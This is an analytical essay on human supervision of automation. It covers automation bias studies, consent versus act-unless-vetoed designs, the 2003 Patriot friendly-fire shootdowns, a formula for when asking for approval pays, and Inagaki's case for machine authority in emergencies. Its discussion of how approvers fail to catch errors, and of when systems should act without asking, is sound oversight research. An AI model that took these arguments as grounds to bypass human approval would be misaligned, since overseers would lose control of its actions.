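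Going north was reasonable in this case, so starting from the computer's suggestion did no harm. The third case was designed so that the computer would suggest a poor route, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Airline pilots know that storms do not always follow the forecast, and Layton and colleagues wanted to see whether pilots who received the suggestion automatically would be less likely to apply that knowledge. Olson, summarising the study, writes that pilots often followed risky suggestions when the computer had not accounted for where hazardous weather was heading.

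Performance in the study had no apparent relationship with the amount or type of flying experience, or with experience of computers. More flying hours did not reliably lead a pilot to ask what the computer had left out of its calculation. Expertise may still help, since every participant was an expert and the study could not compare them with novices.

Unlike people who approve actions in many real systems, these pilots could look at the weather at different altitudes, draw other routes and compare the fuel each would use. Someone shown only one proposal and two buttons would have to do that work elsewhere or skip it. However, the computer in this study only recommended a route. If it acted with the pilots' consent, it would also load and fly the route, which could introduce the implementation errors that the 757 pilots found hardest to detect. A study of recommendations can therefore test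 whether people will reject a bad plan, but not whether they will notice that a machine is about to carry out a good plan incorrectly.

### Cadets who answered before they saw the advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They then usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

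Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias on the easier pictures, which showed enough for people to check the AI's advice themselves. The public switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0 percent of the trials analysed and the cadets in 3.9 percent, but the trial totals include many in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only trials where it was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets.

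The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a measure of trust in AI, and more of them thought it had many beneficial uses, but they were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response looks like a step towards calibrated trust, although the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the better-tested adviser was no more likely to be right.

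Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but their comparison cannot prove it because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career and won admission to a selective academy. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and many more people had used AI tools by then. In practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing between two answers would produce. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at identifying aircraft does not seem to account for all of it.

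Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. They report it in 45.1 percent of trials for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets, and conclude that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion needs caution. Each person saw five easier pictures and received AI advice on a little under half of them, which would give roughly 1,580 trials for the public and 520 for the cadets. The analysis contains 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include nearly every such trial, even those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice.

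The same way of counting would also make people look better at resisting wrong advice than they were, because a person whose first answer was wrong didn't need to switch when the AI gave the same answer. The comparison between cadets and the public is still informative, but neither set of percentages is strictly a catch rate or a false rejection rate.

Rejecting correct information can do harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own identification instead. A reviewer whose only lesson from experiments on automation bias was to distrust computers could make the same mistake.

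This experiment is limited in what it can show about consent because participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had something to compare it with. Someone who approves an agent's action usually sees the proposal first. Answering first may be one reason people followed wrong advice much less often here than in Skitka's experiment. But the tasks also differed in other ways. Skitka's students had to keep a target centred while they read the aid's instructions, and they had seen the aid succeed many times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A system that is almost always right may therefore be harder to supervise than either experiment suggests.

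### What a real check needs

A person can catch an error only by comparing the proposal with something else. The pilot who had already decided to fly north could compare it with his own plan, and the students could compare it with gauges they knew to be accurate. The comparison is weaker if the other information comes from the same source as the proposal, so a second approver who reads the same summary on the same screen may add little. Olson notes that when procedures require another crew member to confirm an entry, that person catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in similar ways. He recommends that procedures also draw on controllers and dispatchers, who see different information.

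The evidence also has to be visible, and people need time to use it. Both conditions failed in 1995, when another Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The crew were short of time because they had accepted an unexpected offer to land straight ahead. The controller cleared them to a point named Rozo, but the crew entered "R" in the flight computer, which was the code for a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The computer did not flag the odd command, and the aircraft began to turn around while descending among mountains. According to Olson, the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were heading nearly 180 degrees away from their intended course. They were also unsure where they were, because the computer had removed some navigation points from the display when they changed the route.

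Although the crew had entered the command themselves, they faced the same task as someone approving a machine's proposal. They had to work out what the computer was about to do in time to correct it. They knew roughly where the airport was, and a reversal of course is a large and obvious error, so they might well have caught it with more time and a fuller map. An extra request for confirmation would have given them neither, unless it had shown them where the new course led.

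To be competent, an approver needs both general skill at the job and knowledge of how the particular system tends to fail, such as by treating forecasts as certain or deleting altitude limits. The 757 pilots could all fly the aircraft, but many could not predict what its automation would do with a clearance. Without such knowledge, an approver may not know which detail is suspicious, even with ample time and a clear display.

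Making people answerable for their decisions does not reliably make them check the automation's work. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots of aircraft that have computerised cockpits, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other evidence more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this is only weak evidence that having to sign for a decision makes people more careful.

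The same study found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot may believe that she checked an instrument and saw it agree with the computer when it did not. Her account is therefore poor evidence that she made the check, even when she is honest.

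## Is asking first safer than acting unless vetoed?

Asking first is safer when the operator isn't paying attention, because the system then does nothing without a response, whereas a system that acts unless vetoed would go ahead. But if the operator agrees with a bad proposal, the system carries it out under either arrangement. The benefit of asking first therefore depends on how many errors get through because operators don't respond, rather than because they misjudge the proposal.

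Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The operator fails to respond to one in ten of the right actions and one in ten of the wrong ones. Of the rest, she allows all the right ones and stops 60 percent of the wrong ones.

| Invented example: 1,000 proposals, 95% right | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions that go ahead after she considers them | 18 | 18 |
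| Wrong actions that go ahead because she doesn't respond | 0 | 5 |
| Right actions that go ahead | 855 | 950 |
| Right actions blocked because she doesn't respond | 95 | 0 |

Consent prevents five of the 23 errors that would occur under exception. The other 18 happen under both because the operator considers them and sees nothing wrong. Consent also blocks 95 right actions. If a blocked action is lost for good, consent is safer only when a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as the loss of a right one. This threshold depends on the system's accuracy, which is 19 right proposals for every wrong one, and would be the same if the operator ignored half of the proposals. In many settings, though, a blocked action is only delayed until somebody notices it, which does much less harm than losing it.

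Requiring consent also lets an undecided operator keep looking, because the system waits. Under a timed veto, the system acts when the time runs out, so an operator who is still undecided has in effect approved the action.

The example assumes that the operator pays equal attention under both arrangements. But having to approve each action might make her look more closely, or it might teach her to press the button out of habit. Several experiments have compared the two arrangements directly.

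### Experiments with simulated drones

In a 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 12 people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones that searched for targets. They worked under manual control, consent and exception. A decision aid was always correct for some participants and correct 95 percent of the time for the others, and the researchers didn't tell participants which version they had.

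Cummings and Mitchell found in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent, where the system asks first, led to better performance than manual control or exception, where it acts unless vetoed. Consent also produced the best situation awareness, meaning the operators' grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. The participants' own ratings of workload, awareness and trust showed no simple ranking, because the effect of each arrangement depended on the other conditions. The study therefore supports consent as a way to improve performance, but it doesn't show that people trusted the system more when it asked first.

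But a further study by Ruff and other colleagues in 2004 found no difference between consent and exception. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) compared pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background as they operated a simulated unmanned aircraft. Performance, workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between consent and exception, or between the three groups.

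These null results don't prove that the arrangements are equally safe. A small experiment can easily miss a modest difference, and an average score can hide a rare but serious error.

Cummings and Mitchell looked for errors of this kind. They asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation, which roughly matched levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The experiment therefore tested a timed veto (level 6) but not consent (level 5). At level 6, the computer armed and fired the weapons, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that the operator could veto it. At the other three levels, operators armed and fired the weapons themselves.

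Chat messages occasionally removed a target from the mission, and an operator who overlooked or forgot one could let a drone destroy something it should have spared. This happened eight times, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. People with the timed veto made more of these errors than those at levels 2 and 4. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) note in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer report on the same experiment, that the timed veto led to the best results on several other measures. Someone who looked only at those measures would have recommended the timed veto, even though it let more wrong strikes through.

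Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. People with the timed veto scored highest on questions about the current situation, perhaps because they had less to do, but they did not check the computer's strikes against the updated list of targets. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't explain why people at level 1, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more errors than those at levels 2 and 4. The differences in wrong strikes between levels were not statistically significant, and eight errors are too few to tell the explanations apart.

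People at level 4 scored lowest in the busy session. Cummings and Mitchell treat this level as the closest to management by consent and conclude that consent, in this form, did worst. The computer's advice at level 4 was about the timetable. It highlighted periods when the operator would be overloaded and suggested asking to postpone a strike. People asked for too many postponements and fell behind on more urgent work. The computer never prepared a strike and then asked for permission to fire, so the result is little evidence of whether such a request would have reminded people that a target was off the list.

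Cummings and Mitchell advise against letting automation act unless vetoed (management by exception) when a wrong action would do great harm, as with weapons, but think it may suit reconnaissance. Their advice is reasonable, though it rests more on how bad a wrong strike would be than on the eight errors they report.

Broader evidence suggests that whether the computer asks first or acts unless vetoed may matter less than whether it selects the action at all. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on many kinds of automation. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to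 selecting actions.

Consent and exception both lie beyond that point, because in each the computer has already chosen what to do. Replacing a timed veto with an approval request may therefore recover only part of what people lost when they stopped working out the action for themselves. The meta-analysis did not isolate this change, so it does not show how large that part is.

### When should a supervisor step in?

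With a timed veto, the automation at least announces each action. In broader forms of management by exception, the automation or other people keep working, and the supervisor has to decide whether anything needs attention. Dekker and Woods studied this problem with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher (who follows an airline's flights from the ground). They asked the group to imagine a future system in which pilots chose their own routes and controllers stepped in only when something went wrong.

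In one scenario, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed. One controller proposed taking control of all the approaching aircraft and keeping them five miles apart, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would swamp a busy controller with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would leave them mixed with others that were still choosing their own routes. A general warning would hardly help, since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually, one controller asked whether they needed to do anything.

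Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. If they intervene early, they have little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones are in danger. If they wait, they have better evidence but less time to use it, and must give detailed instructions to a few aircraft while the situation worsens. Dekker and Woods argue that neither training nor experience can remove this dilemma, because gathering evidence uses up the time needed to act on it.

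Controllers may also find it hard to learn when to intervene. When an early intervention works, nothing bad happens, so nobody finds out whether it was necessary. Controllers may then wait longer, until a near miss frightens them into acting early again.

An alarm does not solve the problem, because someone has to set the point at which it sounds, and Dekker and Woods say designers typically set it too early or too late. If it sounds late, the controller takes over a situation that is already deteriorating. They recommend that the automation instead report growing difficulty, so that the supervisor can look into the cause and perhaps help before the automation fails.

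This was an exploratory study with six participants, who discussed still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit. It didn't test consent, so it can't show that consent would work better. Consent would remove one source of the dilemma, because the controller would know from each request when to look. But the controller would then have to deal with every aircraft individually, and planners proposed the new system to avoid that.

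### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, which is management by consent. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

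Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes the shootdowns as a failure of management by exception. She writes that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, used displays that were confusing and often wrong, and lacked training for such a complex system. Investigations of the two incidents support much of this, but they also found that people gave orders that led to the launches.

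The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it did not answer the coded radio signal that Patriot used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

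The Patriot crew launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide. Cummings gives a figure of ten seconds, but she doesn't say which shootdown she means, and the two figures may describe different stages of the process. Waiting might have saved the Tornado. The British investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified it, because its flight path was about to change.

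The F/A-18 was flying back to its aircraft carrier on 2 April. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what led to the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had left Patriot units in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". The commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement, so they had added a makeshift form of consent to a system designed to act unless vetoed.

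Then two Patriot batteries reported an incoming missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the military's finding that the matching reports made the operators and their command centre "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no enemy missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

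The officer gave the permission that the system was waiting for without realising that it was permission. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account. The Post reports instead that the centre ordered the launch, which makes it sound like a deliberate decision to fire.

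### Why the operators believed the computer

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley argues that the mode suited that task but not the lower, more crowded airspace where Patriot operated, in which aircraft are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first deployed Patriot, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. This changed after the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army very confident in Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

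Training reinforced this trust. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but that operator training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army's culture encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system without question. They could master the drills without learning when the computer was likely to be wrong.

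The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack and were a poor match for the war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same airspace, so even a very low rate of misidentification could lead to a shootdown.

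Patriot can look extremely reliable or quite dangerous, depending on whether its mistakes are counted per mission or per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 missions, or one in every 20,500. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so the two mistakes made up 18 percent of them. The second figure was the relevant one for an operator deciding whether to fire, because hundreds of hours of correctly leaving friendly aircraft alone gave little reason to trust the system when it identified a target.

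### Would consent have saved the aircraft?

A consent requirement alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The public accounts leave some doubt about which mode the Tornado's battery was using. But the crew had about a minute, believed a missile was coming towards them and followed their rules, so there is little reason to think another request would have changed their answer.

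Requiring consent would have had a better chance of saving the F/A-18. A request to fire at a particular target would have separated the decision to fire from the decision to get ready, and the officer would at least have known that a yes meant firing. However, the officer and both batteries thought a missile was heading for American troops, so the answer might well have been yes. The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, but both had misidentified the same object.

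Catching either mistake required evidence that the computer had not already misread. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked some of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with this picture. The battery also did not have the codes loaded for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

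After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a much stricter form of consent, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have caused.

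The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, but it said this would require changes to the software, displays and training. It called for better identification equipment and better sharing of information between air defence systems as well. In Hawley's experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever authority the crew has on paper, so changing the mode alone may not be enough.

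### The Navy's different approach

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, has modes much like Patriot's. It can identify a threat and leave the crew to fire, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Navy nevertheless gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each target, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the identification equipment might not be working properly.

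This approach has not prevented every mistake. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. In December 2024, another Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected.

The Gettysburg's crew had some of the same problems as the Patriot crews. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the network for sharing information between ships and jets had both been failing for weeks. People on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The Navy's investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

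These cases show that a crew can make the same kind of mistake whether its training favours the computer's judgement or its own. They don't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer overall, because the two services face different threats and mistaken shootdowns are rare. People were also slow to use a veto on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. One of the aircrew radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

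## When is asking not worth the delay?

Asking for approval is not worth the delay when the approver catches few errors, or when a correct action loses much of its value while the system waits.

### A rule for when to ask

Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong action and G the gain from a right one, both compared with doing nothing. A system that acts without asking gains, on average, (1 − p)·G − p·L from each proposal.

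If the system asks first, the approver stops some wrong actions but also some right ones. Let d be the catch rate, f the false rejection rate and c the cost of asking, such as the approver's time. The average gain is then (1 − p)·(1 − f)·G − p·(1 − d)·L − c. Subtracting the gain without asking leaves p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·G − c, so asking pays when

**p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·G + c**

The left side is the harm the approver prevents, and the right side is the value of the good actions she refuses plus whatever is lost by asking her.

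Suppose that one proposal in 100 is wrong, and that the approver refuses 2 percent of right proposals. A wrong action loses 1,000 units of value, a right one gains 10, and each request loses 1. If the approver catches half of the errors, asking prevents an average loss of 5 per proposal and loses about 1.2, so the system should ask. If she catches only 5 percent, asking prevents a loss of 0.5 and still loses about 1.2. With these numbers, she has to catch about 12 percent of the errors for asking to be worthwhile. A designer therefore needs to know the catch rate, which researchers have begun to measure for people who supervise coding agents.

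The rule compares asking only with acting unasked, so a designer who forgets that the system could also not act at all can draw the wrong conclusion. In the example, the system loses an average of 0.1 per proposal if it never asks, and about 0.8 if it asks someone who catches 5 percent of the errors. Removing the request would reduce the loss, but stopping the system from taking these actions would be better still. An ineffective approver is a reason to drop the request only if the system is good enough to act alone.

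Asking also becomes less useful as a system improves. If one proposal in 1,000 were wrong, even the approver who catches half of the errors would prevent a loss of only 0.5 per proposal. But asking can still be well worthwhile in some cases when the average error rate is low. Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong, all the errors fall in a tenth of the cases, and the system can identify those cases. One in ten of those proposals is wrong, so even an approver who catches 5 percent of the errors prevents a loss of 5 per request, at a cost of about 1.2. The system should ask about that tenth and act alone on the rest.

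The rule so far applies when a right action is worth as much after the approver answers as before. If waiting reduces its value from G to G′, the right side of the rule becomes (1 − p)·(G − (1 − f)·G′) + c. The table applies this to the approver who catches half of the errors, assuming that a right action loses half its value every ten seconds.

| Invented example: time to answer | Value of a right action by then | Loss that asking prevents | Cost of asking |
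|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 5 seconds | 7.1 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 20 seconds | 2.5 | 5 | 8.5 |

Asking stops being worthwhile after a delay of about seven seconds, even though the approver still catches the same share of errors. She might catch more if she took longer, so a fuller calculation would let the catch rate rise with time. The best delay would then be the point at which the harm from waiting another second equals the benefit of the extra checking.

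The rule is based only on the results of each action, but people have other reasons to want a say. A patient may refuse a treatment that would help her, and her right to refuse doesn't depend on how often she is correct. An organisation may want a named person to be responsible for a decision. Approving actions may also keep someone practised enough to take over when the automation fails. Because that benefit comes later, it is not included in the sums above.

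### Who should decide to reject a take-off?

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that safety sometimes requires the machine to decide. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), he concluded from a probability analysis that it is "not wise to stick to" the principle that a human must always be in control. His best-known example is an airliner whose engine seems to fail during the take-off run.

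The standard procedure depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. Below V1, the pilot should reject the take-off and stop. From V1 onwards, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The procedure is simple but hard to follow, because pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide and start to slow the aircraft. Inagaki notes that aircraft run off the runway every year after pilots inappropriately reject a take-off.

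Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a mathematical model of this decision. The sensor in the model can give a false alert. The pilot can also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or can hesitate because he can't tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both have costs, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

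- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- When it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate, the computer should have authority.
- At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

Whether asking is worth the delay depends on the aircraft's speed. Far below V1, a pilot who takes an extra second can still stop, and he may notice something that the sensor missed. Just below V1, the same second can take the aircraft past V1, after which it should no longer try to stop. Asking for his approval would not help there, because he would need that second to answer.

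Improving the cockpit display may be less drastic than switching authority between pilot and computer, but it led to less accurate decisions in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray. Existing cockpits showed the words "Engine failure", which mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot had to interpret them under pressure. Inagaki proved that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display supported the decision directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort".

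The proof shows that always giving humans authority can be worse than a flexible rule, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how often sensors and pilots go wrong. An airline would still need evidence that a particular computer was reliable enough to decide, at 150 miles an hour, whether to stop, when stopping for a false alert could cause an accident.

Inagaki also cites a more general argument by the engineer William Rouse. People need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid. If they had enough attention for that, they could probably do the task themselves. Approval requests have the same problem, because they take some of the operator's attention when the automation is supposed to relieve her.

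A computer simulation of a nuclear power station gives this some support. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a steam generator, including closing a valve to stop coolant flowing through one pipe. They compared consent, a timed veto, and a system that acts and then informs the operator (levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), and varied the reliability of the operator and the automation. The timed veto gave the shortest expected time to finish, and acting first gave the lowest mental workload. Consent was not the best on either measure, but the simulated operators could behave only as the researchers had programmed them to.

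Experiments with people have given mixed results. Inagaki describes one by Hilburn and colleagues in which performance was slightly worse when automation took over a task by itself than when it needed the operator's approval. But Harris and colleagues found that letting people decide when to call on automation could be less helpful if their workload changed suddenly. In another experiment, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to, so the fatigue that makes a person need automation can also keep her from using it.

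### Warning a driver or braking for her

Cars pose a similar problem, and many more people face it. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) considers a driver who hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. The computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes. Like a request for approval, a warning depends on the driver responding in time.

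To prevent an accident by braking, the computer has to recognise the danger and detect that the driver isn't reacting. For a warning to prevent one, the driver also has to respond in time. Suppose the computer recognises 95 percent of dangers and is right 99 percent of the time about a driver who isn't braking. If its errors about the traffic and about the driver are independent, automatic braking works in 94 percent of cases. If 80 percent of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning works in 75 percent.

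The computer will also make mistakes when the road is safe, equally often under both designs. An unnecessary warning is only annoying, but unnecessary emergency braking may cause another car to hit the driver from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer could make fewer of these mistakes by waiting for more information. A system that brakes can wait until the last moment, but a system that warns must leave the driver time to react.

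False alarms also make later warnings less effective. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. Sounding a warning early to give drivers more time to react may therefore lead them to spend that time doubting the warning.

Drivers accept some kinds of intervention more readily than others. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings and automatic action in a driving simulator whose computer never made a mistake. In one situation, the car braked for a driver who had failed to. In another, it stopped the driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. Automatic action prevented accidents better than warnings in both situations, because some drivers disregarded the warnings. The drivers readily accepted the braking but did not fully accept the blocked lane change.

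Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. They propose a compromise for lane changes, in which the steering wheel becomes stiffer and the driver can push through the resistance if she thinks the computer is wrong. This loses some of the safety benefit, since drivers will sometimes push through when the computer is right, but it protects them from the computer's mistakes.

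### Trust in a machine that doesn't ask

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied how people's trust changed when automation could take over decisions in an emergency. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake. It also fell when the automation was right but the person disagreed with it, so operators could lose trust in a system because of their own misunderstanding.

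The researchers also looked at safety actions that the automation took without allowing the person to intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was completely reliable, but it tended to decline when the automation was highly reliable but made occasional mistakes. This is a difficulty for Inagaki's proposal, because no real system is completely reliable. Itoh and colleagues concluded that people need to understand the situation to accept such automation.

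Moray, Inagaki and Itoh continued this research in a 2000 study of time-critical fault management. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review written for European air traffic control, discusses it with related studies by Moray and others. Together, the studies found that the system's reliability strongly affected trust. Its effect on people's self-confidence depended on how easily they could separate their own contribution from the automation's. Trust fell when the automation's diagnoses were wrong or merely looked wrong, while self-confidence fell after accidents.

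Some of this research suggests that people adjust their trust quickly. In a model that Lee and Moray developed from experiments with a simulated industrial plant, only the last one or two experiences during a session affected trust. Fast adjustment is useful if the next decision is minutes away. But according to the review, some emergencies leave no time for an operator to reconsider her trust and then decide, so Inagaki gives the automation overriding authority in those cases. Designers, regulators and users then have to decide beforehand whether to trust it.

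### The case for keeping the pilot in command

Billings, who gave management by consent its early definition in aviation, started from the opposite position, that the human operator must be in command. He held that to stay in command, the pilot has to be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation. US regulations make the pilot responsible for the safety of the flight and give him almost unlimited authority to fulfil that responsibility. Inagaki (2018), in *人間中心の自動化* ("Human-Centred Automation"), explains that the pilot needs this authority because he would lose time if he had to ask someone's permission before acting to prevent an accident. Delay can therefore be a reason for human authority as well as against it.

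Billings's further reason was that nobody can list in advance everything that may happen to an aircraft. He cited the United Airlines DC-10 whose engine failed catastrophically in 1989 before the plane reached Sioux City, and an Aloha Airlines 737 whose fuselage failed in flight. People can reason under uncertainty and draw on similar experiences when they meet a problem no designer foresaw. A probability model like Inagaki's can include false alerts and hesitant pilots, but it can't account for an event its author hasn't thought of.

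He also warned against "insubordinate" automation. Some engine controllers of his time reduced an engine to idle if it turned too fast, without checking whether the aircraft's other engines were working. This protected the engine but could destroy the aircraft if the others had failed. For similar reasons, he opposed hard limits on what pilots could do with the controls. Several crews had saved their aircraft by exceeding the permitted forces, though this damaged the aircraft. He preferred soft limits, which warn or resist the pilot but let him continue.

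The two positions overlap. Billings accepted that designers must use automation for tasks so urgent that people may be unable to do them effectively. Inagaki and Sheridan want people to be able to take authority back from the machine when they need to. A pilot can remain in command of a system that acts without asking, as long as he can understand and override it. The two positions differ mainly over the few seconds when he has no time to do either.

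Inagaki finds a possible example in the 1995 crash near Cali. When the Boeing 757's warning system detected the mountain, the pilots applied full thrust and tried to climb, but they had forgotten that the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still extended. He argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. If so, retracting the brakes would almost never be wrong, and by the rule above, asking first would gain almost nothing. Retraction would also serve the pilots' evident intention to climb, so it need not be insubordinate in Billings's sense.

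### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on something else or unconscious after a hard turn. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and pulls up if a crash is imminent. Inagaki, drawing on a 1999 description, explains that the computer first warns the pilot and does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard enough. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control. Inagaki places the system at level 6, the timed veto.

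Asking for approval would defeat the purpose of a system that climbs to prevent a crash, because an unconscious pilot can't answer. The climb can save a life and an aircraft, but only if it starts within seconds. A mistaken climb usually does much less harm than a crash, though it could spoil an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft. Patriot operators also had little time to veto, but there a wrong action meant firing a missile at a friendly crew.

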